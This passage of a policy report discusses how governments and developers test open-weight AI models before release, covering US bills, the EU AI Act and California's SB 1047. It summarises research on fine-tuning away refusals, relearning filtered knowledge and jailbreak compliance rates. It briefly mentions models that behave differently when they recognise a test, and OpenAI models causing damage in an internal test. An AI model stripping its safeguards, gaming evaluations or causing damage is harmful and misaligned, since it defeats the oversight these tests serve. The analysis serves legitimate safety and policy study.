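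Warner's bill would not let the NSA stop a release. The agency would share guidance, which the developer could ignore. The penalty is for failing to provide access, and starts at $100,000 for each day the model remains available without the guidance. PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that a developer would first get seven days' notice to withdraw the model and avoid the fine. That remedy was designed for a closed service. A developer who has published weights can't withdraw them, so a court would have to decide whether the daily fine should continue.

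Other proposals go further. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a compulsory programme at the Energy Department. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that developers couldn't put an advanced system on the market until they had shown that they complied with the programme. Complying might only mean handing over the required information, which is easier than proving that a model is safe. In September 2026 Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models, and involving federal courts if the government wanted to block an unsafe release. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that companies could challenge a decision to block a release in court, and that Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules.

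In October Warner and two fellow Democrats introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed independent audits to verify that developers met federal safeguards before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

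The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes using tests to get more open models published. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In exchange, the institute would have them commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute's motive is competition with China, whose open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones.

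The institute admits that few models may be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the laboratories' trade secrets. Under the exchange, a company that would rather sell closed models might also be happy for its open version to fail the tests, so the evaluators would have to be independent of the company whether it wanted the model to pass or fail.

| Proposal | Who would test | What happens to a model that does badly |
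|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies, if the developer volunteers | The developer may still release it |
| Warner's S. 5061 | The NSA, whether or not the developer agrees | The NSA gives guidance, and the developer may still release it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department | It stays off the market until the developer complies with the programme |
| Senate talks of September 2026 | Government auditors | The government may try to block it, and the developer may go to court |
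| Manhattan Institute's exchange | Independent evaluators | The developer keeps the weights private |

### How to test a model that anyone will be able to change

Evaluators can test a closed service as customers will use it, including the filters around the model. Before an open release, they have to predict what people who download the model will be able to do with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this difference changes the test. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models.

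Evaluators begin by deciding what would be too dangerous. In biology, for example, a model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold lower for an open release than for a closed one, because the developer can't filter answers or ban users afterwards. They would also consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could cope. For instance, a country whose DNA suppliers check every order can tolerate a more capable biology model than one whose suppliers don't.

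The evaluators then test the model with its safeguards in place. This result matters a great deal for a closed service, although the evaluators must also try to get past the safeguards. For an open release, it shows only the minimum help a misuser could get from the model.

Evaluators estimate the most that a misuser could get from a model by removing the refusals from a copy and training it to do as well as possible in the dangerous field. They have to assume an attacker with skill and money, even if most users have neither, because one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a protected model and a stripped one widens as models get larger. They also warn that tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

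Next comes the comparison with models that are already public. Suppose evaluators score dangerous help from 0 to 100, and allow up to 60 for a closed service and 50 for an open release. A new model scores 15 with its safeguards, so it would pass easily as a closed service. The altered copy scores 55, while the best public model, altered in the same way, scores 52. Publishing the new model would add

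55 − 52 = 3 points,

which is very little, but the model is still over the limit for an open release. If regulators looked only at what each release added, ten releases of this kind would take the public level from 52 to 82. If they looked only at the limit, they would block a model that gives attackers almost nothing new. They need both figures, and no formula tells them how to weigh one against the other.

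For the final decision on release, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, provided the risk stays broadly acceptable even after others modify the model. Developers should release a yellow model in stages or with restrictions, such as giving access only to approved researchers, and withhold a red one until they have reduced the risk.

They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first let approved security partners evaluate the model, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay may have given defenders some time, but Anthropic's researchers later got past the published model's safeguards in most of their simulated attempts. By the framework's standard, full release was right only if the risk was acceptable without those safeguards.

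### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They tested the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

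The researchers trained a copy of the model to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. They also tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, by training it on specialist problems with access to web search, and in hacking, by training it on puzzles from security competitions. They then compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

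In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. It was good at written questions but did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

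Training made much less difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and extra training in hacking did little to fix them.

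OpenAI judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields, and the altered gpt-oss was on average no more capable than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add a little to what open models could do in biology without advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release them.

The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training. Other limits would make the study understate the model's abilities. The training sets were small, the model's software tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for the steps an attacker would need. An outside team with a different idea of how to misuse the model might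 have got further. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to publish.

The study also suggests that modest filtering of dangerous material from training data achieves little. Tse and colleagues consider data filtering among the most durable defences available for open models, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. But OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model that got the full amount. The result doesn't refute the case for stricter filtering, because much of the biology data remained.

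The hacking results were out of date fourteen months later, when GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks on Firefox. Wallace and colleagues had expected something like this, and warned that a series of small steps could take open models past the danger threshold. Their study is therefore now more useful for its method than as reassurance about open weights.

### What governments have tested

Governments have tested several open-weight models, but mostly after the weights were public. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, evaluated DeepSeek's models. The Manhattan Institute reports that the most secure one complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at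 least as well as any of the DeepSeek models, so open-weight models are not inherently poor at resisting such attacks.

These figures are most useful to a company that wants to build a product on a model. They are less useful for assessing deliberate misuse, because an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away whether they hold 6 or 92 per cent of the time.

The British tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, showed defenders what to prepare for. The tests could not have changed whether the models were published, because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot had already decided to publish them.

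### When a test turns into a ban

Suppose a regulator can refuse the release of a model that fails a safety test, and a closed model and an open one both give dangerous help with cyberattacks once their safeguards are removed. The closed model's developer can improve its filters, limit the riskiest functions to approved customers and take the test again. The open model's developer has neither of those options, but it can retrain the model on cleaner data, publish a weaker one or keep the weights private. If the retrained model still fails, the refusal amounts to a ban on releasing that model, although the developer may still sell access through its own servers.

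Even a rule worded identically for open and closed models would therefore stop more open releases. This would benefit Anthropic, which sells closed models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Sacks accused the company of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied. He does have an interest in such a rule, but companies can't correct a published model file the way they can correct a service. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which may make open models safer and so help more of them pass.

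A testing requirement does much less if the government cannot block release. Under Warner's bill, the NSA could find that a model helps attackers break into hospitals and tell the developer, but the bill would not stop the company from publishing the weights on the twenty-second day. The three-week wait would still be of some use, because officials could warn the makers of vulnerable software. A developer that ignored the NSA's warning might also find it harder to defend itself in court.

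This information is also more useful for closed models, because their developers can act on the NSA's guidance after release as well as before. With open weights, advice that arrives on day 22 is too late, and King & Spalding note that the bill has no provision for tests that overrun. A power to delay publication until the tests are complete would fill that gap without giving the NSA a permanent veto.

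### Objections and replies

A test like OpenAI's requires specialist engineers and a large computing budget. This adds little to the cost of training a frontier model, and exempting less capable models would spare most small developers. People who modify large models are harder to exempt. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and no agency could spend three weeks testing each one. A regulator could instead rely on the test of the original model, which should already include an estimate of what modification can achieve. It could then require a new test only from a developer who spends more on modification than the evaluators assumed an attacker would.

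Critics also fear that large companies would shape the tests to suit themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory tests by CAISI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* observes that such reviews would favor large, well-funded firms and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market. Leading AI companies have also proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding. Such a body would increase the risk, because developers of closed models could set the standards for their open competitors. Government testers and published criteria would reduce that risk.

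The American programme has government testers but no published criteria. CyberScoop reports that the benchmark is secret and that companies have significant influence over which models it covers. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards. Officials have a good reason to keep some test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass published questions and attackers could learn from those questions. Officials could still publish the thresholds, the reasons for a decision and a route of appeal.

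The London law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the summer's most instructive incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, did not involve open weights. OpenAI's models caused the damage during an internal test, so a check before public release would have come too late. This is a good argument for supervising tests and internal use more strictly, but a weaker one against testing open models, because supervision inside OpenAI would not stop another company from posting dangerous weights online.

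Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process, The Straits Times reports. He exaggerated, but obsolescence is a serious problem when testing open-weight models. People can later connect a published model to better software tools or to documents it wasn't trained on, and it may then do things the evaluators never observed. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. A regulator can order a new test of a closed service and have the developer change it, but a new test of an open model can only provide information about a model that is already in circulation.

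Evaluators can allow for later improvements in tools by testing with the best ones available and leaving a margin below the danger threshold. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, because next year's tools will push a model past the threshold if the margin is too small, and the regulator will refuse harmless models if it is too large. Tse and colleagues accept that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open models than for closed ones. That uncertainty is probably the best argument for staged release, which lets evaluators learn from real use before the decision becomes final.

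The hardest objection to strict American tests is that, like a national ban, they would not bind a laboratory in Beijing and might send users to its models. Amodei's answer is to make the tests global. The present American system is badly suited to that, because no Chinese developer could prepare for a classified benchmark, and few would give the NSA an unpublished model. However, an open developer has less to lose by sharing it early than a closed one, since it plans to publish the same model within weeks.

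More realistically, each government could test its own developers' models against shared thresholds and exchange the results. China's draft export rules would already require developers of the largest models to file with the Commerce Ministry before publishing, and officials could ask for a test at that point. Z.ai's participation in the framework suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts the basic method. But the framework is voluntary, and neither government could easily check whether the other's testers had been honest until the weights were public.

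### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Before the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Warner told Reuters in *'I'm not a doomer'* that the United States had to work with China, France, the United Arab Emirates and other countries on AI safety. The summit's main result was narrower. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* describes a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Washington also announced a continuing dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. An incident channel helps one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't commit either of them to testing models before release. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an agreement on common release tests.

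Cooperation among America's allies is more technical. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. The network has no power to approve or refuse a release, and the EU requires evaluations under its own law. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* supports a uniform international standard because differing national rules raise companies' costs, though it prefers voluntary standards to mandates.

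The network's first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were already public. American and Chinese testers could also begin with public models, by running the same tests on Kimi K3 and gpt-oss and comparing their scores. Neither side would have to hand over an unpublished model, and both would learn whether they measure danger the same way before either had to rely on the other's results.

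## The European Union's duties to test and mitigate

The European Union requires developers to test the most capable models and reduce their dangers, whether or not they publish the weights. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not ban open weights or require developers to get a licence. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

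### When an open licence helps

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market. Providers must write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers from the first two duties, but not the other two, if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use.

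Many open-weight licences don't qualify for this relief. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer loses it by charging for commercial use, or by collecting users' personal data in return for access, unless the data is strictly for security. A licence that caps the volume of use probably wouldn't qualify either.

The relief also ends once a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American and Chinese export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the Act's threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, and a provider can argue that its own model is an exception. An open licence alone doesn't exempt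 a model that poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The last duty matters even for a company that plans to publish the weights, because a thief who published them early would make the evaluation pointless.

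### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

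Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes down which risks it will examine and what level of each it would accept. It must cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, compares the results with its own limits, leaving a safety margin, and adds safeguards where needed. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not release the model. Otherwise, if it decides to release the model, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why. After release, it must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

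The Code has no separate procedure for open weights, but several of its measures affect them. Developers must build safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to distribute the model. One listed mitigation is to hold the weights back at first. The security measures stop applying once the weights are public, and they don't cover a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

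A developer following the Code can therefore publish a very capable model if it can defend the claim that the risk is acceptable even after others modify the model. The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite conclusions.

### A model from Singapore and a firm in Milan

Suppose a company in Singapore with no office in Europe trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and posts the weights on Hugging Face under a free licence, at no charge. The company is still a provider, because the rules apply to developers outside the EU and to models offered free of charge, according to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and appoint a representative in the EU. Hosting the weights doesn't make Hugging Face the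 provider.

A software firm in Milan downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on insurance claims. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations.

Fine-tuning on the scale calculated earlier for the draft treaty takes about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 175,000 times less. If the Singapore company hasn't disclosed its training compute, the Milan firm uses a third of the 10²⁵ threshold instead, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, still far more than the fine-tuning takes. The Commission expects few current modifications to count, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's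 Legal Edge, 2025).

| Who | Duties under the rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| The Singapore developer | All of them, including evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security |
| Hugging Face, as host | None |
| The Milan firm, after ordinary fine-tuning | None |
| The Milan firm, if it used more than a third of the original compute | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary for its own changes, and all the duties for systemic risk |

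The last row is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Milan firm may still have duties under other parts of the Act if it sells a product. If the product is a chatbot, the firm has to make sure customers are told that they are talking to a machine. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as pricing life insurance, begin in December 2027.

The compute test spares the insurance firm from repeating an expensive evaluation after a small change. But it also exempts someone who trains the model's refusals away and posts the result, because that takes very little compute. The Act leaves the original developer to anticipate such changes, which is reasonable for dangers that evaluators can simulate before release. If a new modification method later undermines the developer's risk assessment, the Code requires the developer to update the assessment, but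 the developer can't change the copies that other people already hold.

The Singapore company could try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in its licence. Under the guidelines, a European firm that built the model into a product anyway would count as the model's provider. The Milan firm would have to evaluate a model it hadn't trained, so it would probably choose another one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

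A developer that can't control access to a model has to build safeguards into the weights, delay releasing the weights, or keep them private. One such safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

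The filter flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list drawn from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

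The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to discard many of the standard multiple-choice questions, because a model could score 46 per cent just by picking the longest answer. When the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge.

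O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on 305 million fragments of the kind of text that had been filtered out of their training data. The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous topics. Firms like the one in Milan could therefore remove that kind of safeguard by accident.

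Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and they answered well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with the question. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached. An attacker could use a search tool to supply the missing text, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could also read the search results directly. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data brought no clear benefit.

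The models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could use them to make something harmful. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, filtering will probably do little against cyberattacks, since much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge that customers want the model to have.

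### Results from 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026) later improved the filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Removing words and phrases also did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

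Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training a model to get worse at medicine while it learned everything else. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.09 million fragments of medical text to bring a 1.03-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters.

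In absolute terms the attack was still tiny. At six operations per parameter and fragment, it took

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations,

which a chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in about half a minute. The figure slightly understates the protection, because it measures how well the model predicts medical text, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one after a longer attack. But a method that makes an attack 20 times harder achieves little if the attack was almost free to begin with.

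Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked out such costs in dollars. They left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability and cost at most about 80 dollars, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. They also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model.

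That condition may be filtering's main protection. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology and other test materials they used had cost more than $200,000 to prepare, and that someone collecting truly dangerous material would need expert help. Filtering therefore works best where the missing knowledge is scarce, and much less well where the data are public, as the viral sequences were. It can still stop casual misuse, but not a skilled group that restores the knowledge and shares the result.

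Regulators could not rely on any of these methods to make a dangerous model safe to publish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as unsolved. If a model remains dangerous after filtering, the developer can release it in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, to give defenders time to prepare. If the risk would still be unacceptable once the weights are public, the developer has to keep them private to comply with the Code.

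### What the Commission could do about a published model

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the provider. Although these are requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined.

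The Act defines withdrawal as keeping an AI system from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from users or disabling it. Both definitions were written for complete products rather than model files. If the Commission recalled the Singapore company's model, the company could close its download page, shut down its online service and warn the customers it knew about, but it couldn't disable the copy on the Milan firm's server. Some common free licences, including Apache 2.0, also grant rights that the developer can't revoke.

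The request would bind only the provider. To remove copies that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, the Commission would need another legal basis, perhaps the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Most European companies would probably stop using a recalled model because their customers and insurers would object. But these companies are not the likely misusers, and an American ban on commercial use would have the same limitation.

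The Commission can achieve much more before publication. A provider has to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may be months before release. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. If it found a serious danger, it could tell the provider to keep the weights private. But the provider doesn't have to wait for approval, so the Commission has to notice the danger and act before the release date.

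### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, the first of which asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers that reportedly included makers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

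The Commission didn't name the recipients. On 11 October the Arabic news site Arab48 reported that officials were reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and that the requests didn't imply any breach. Since most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, some of the recipients probably do too. If the Commission asked those companies about monitoring, they would have found it hard to answer for downloaded copies.

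By early December the Commission had not announced any fine, restriction, withdrawal or recall against a provider of open weights. This is weak evidence of how it would treat a dangerous release, because investigations take longer than four months and officials had only begun to collect information.

### Objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers complain that the relief spares them some paperwork but does not apply to the most commercially important models. They also face duties written for closed services, whose operators can count their users' attempts at misuse. A group of volunteers that publishes a file has no users to monitor and may not agree on which member is the provider. Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

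The threshold exempts most of them from the heavier duties. A chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 6.9 million hours to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At Maiwald and colleagues' price of 4 dollars an hour, that would cost about 28 million dollars. A developer that can spend this much on one training run can usually afford an evaluation. The objection about monitoring is stronger, but the Commission could address it by accepting public reports of misuse and periodic tests of popular derivatives in place of user records.

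A related risk is that foreign developers will exclude Europe rather than comply. European firms would then lose useful models, while criminals would download them anyway. The risk depends on how burdensome the duties turn out to be, and a developer that wants European customers has good reason to accept a moderate burden.

### Objections that the duties are too weak

Others think the Act leaves too much to the developer. CFG, a Brussels think tank, points out in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that no commonly adopted standard says when an advanced model is safe to publish, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It wants safety institutes to set shared thresholds, with more openness for models that prove safer, and wants approved researchers to have access to models too risky for general release.

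Shared thresholds would fix the Code's biggest weakness for open weights, because a developer that sets its own threshold too high can't recall a model once it is published. Defenders of the present system can reply that the science isn't advanced enough for fixed limits, and that the AI Office can reject a developer's reasoning. Even so, the Office could publish provisional limits for biology and cyberattacks now and revise them as tests improve.

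The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office can hire outside experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers. But a unit of that size would struggle to examine several frontier models in the weeks before their release.

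Political pressure may also discourage enforcement. According to Soares, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers early. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years, and she wanted regulators to focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

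The compute threshold will also miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, unless the Commission lowers it or designates models individually. Designation is better suited to open weights, since officials could base it on what a model can do after fine-tuning. But they would need that evidence before the release, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to tell them that a model is coming.

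## California's SB 1047 and the duty to be able to shut a model down

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and guard against catastrophic misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill never banned open weights by name, but its first version required developers to be able to shut a model down, which they could not have done once other people had the weights. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed that requirement over the six months after the first version.

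### What the first version required

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models that could be expected to perform as well. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". A capability was hazardous if it could help cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks or crimes the model committed by itself. It counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The developer also had to allow for what outside experts could achieve by fine-tuning the model.

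A developer that couldn't rule out this danger had to protect the weights against theft and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would set out the tests, the results that would count as safe, and the conditions for shutting the model down. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other non-governmental group. On a broad reading, the duty covered copies held by anyone who had downloaded the weights. On a narrower reading, "a person" meant only whoever was carrying out the shutdown, but a cautious company lawyer would have had to plan for the broad reading.

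### Why nobody could shut down published weights

A developer that wanted to be able to shut down copies on other people's machines could distribute the weights with a program that asks the company's server for permission before each session, but any competent user could run the weights with a different program. A licence could require users to stop on request, and a bank would comply, but someone planning an attack would not. Weights that run only on approved hardware would solve the problem, but Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of such a model.

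The shutdown duty ended if the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities. On the broad reading, the bill's first version would therefore have banned open release of every covered model except those that would stay harmless after modification. It would not have banned all open-source AI, since most models were far below the threshold for coverage. But the exception would have been hardest to obtain for the most capable models.

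### How the duty shrank to the developer's own copies

By 5 June Wiener had limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The amended text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied the shutdown duty only to computers held by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded copies supplied under a licence that the licensor neither negotiated separately nor granted at its discretion, such as the standard licence on a public download page.

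The California Chamber of Commerce found this exclusion hard to interpret and insufficient. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed a simpler definition that left out derivatives the developer doesn't control. Developers could also build the shutdown capability into the hardware they used rather than into the model.

The committee also removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. The Chamber had complained that developers had to decide whether a model was exempt before training it, but could only find out by training it. Without the exemption, the narrower shutdown duty became essential for open weights, because the first definition of shutdown, read broadly, would have prevented developers from publishing any covered model, however harmless.

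In the final text, passed by the California Legislature in late August, a full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the developer's own copies of the model and any derivatives it controlled. An unmodified copy on someone else's computer counted as a derivative, but the developer didn't control it, so the duty didn't apply. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August changes removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies. Courts could still issue injunctions, but an order to delete a published model would have had the same limits as any other recall.

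Operators of large computing clusters kept a shutdown duty for customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. A cluster counted if it could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At an H100's top speed for eight-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 chips.

Someone who rents a single server from a small company to run a published model would not come near this limit.

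| | First version, February 2024 | Version of 5 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | The same, plus covered models that someone fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million |
| Copies the developer must be able to stop | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Those held by the developer or a large computing cluster, except under standard public licences | Those the developer controls |
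| When a modified copy stops being a derivative of the original | Never | When fine-tuning takes more than 25 per cent of the original compute | When fine-tuning reaches both limits in the first row |

### Who answers for a modified copy

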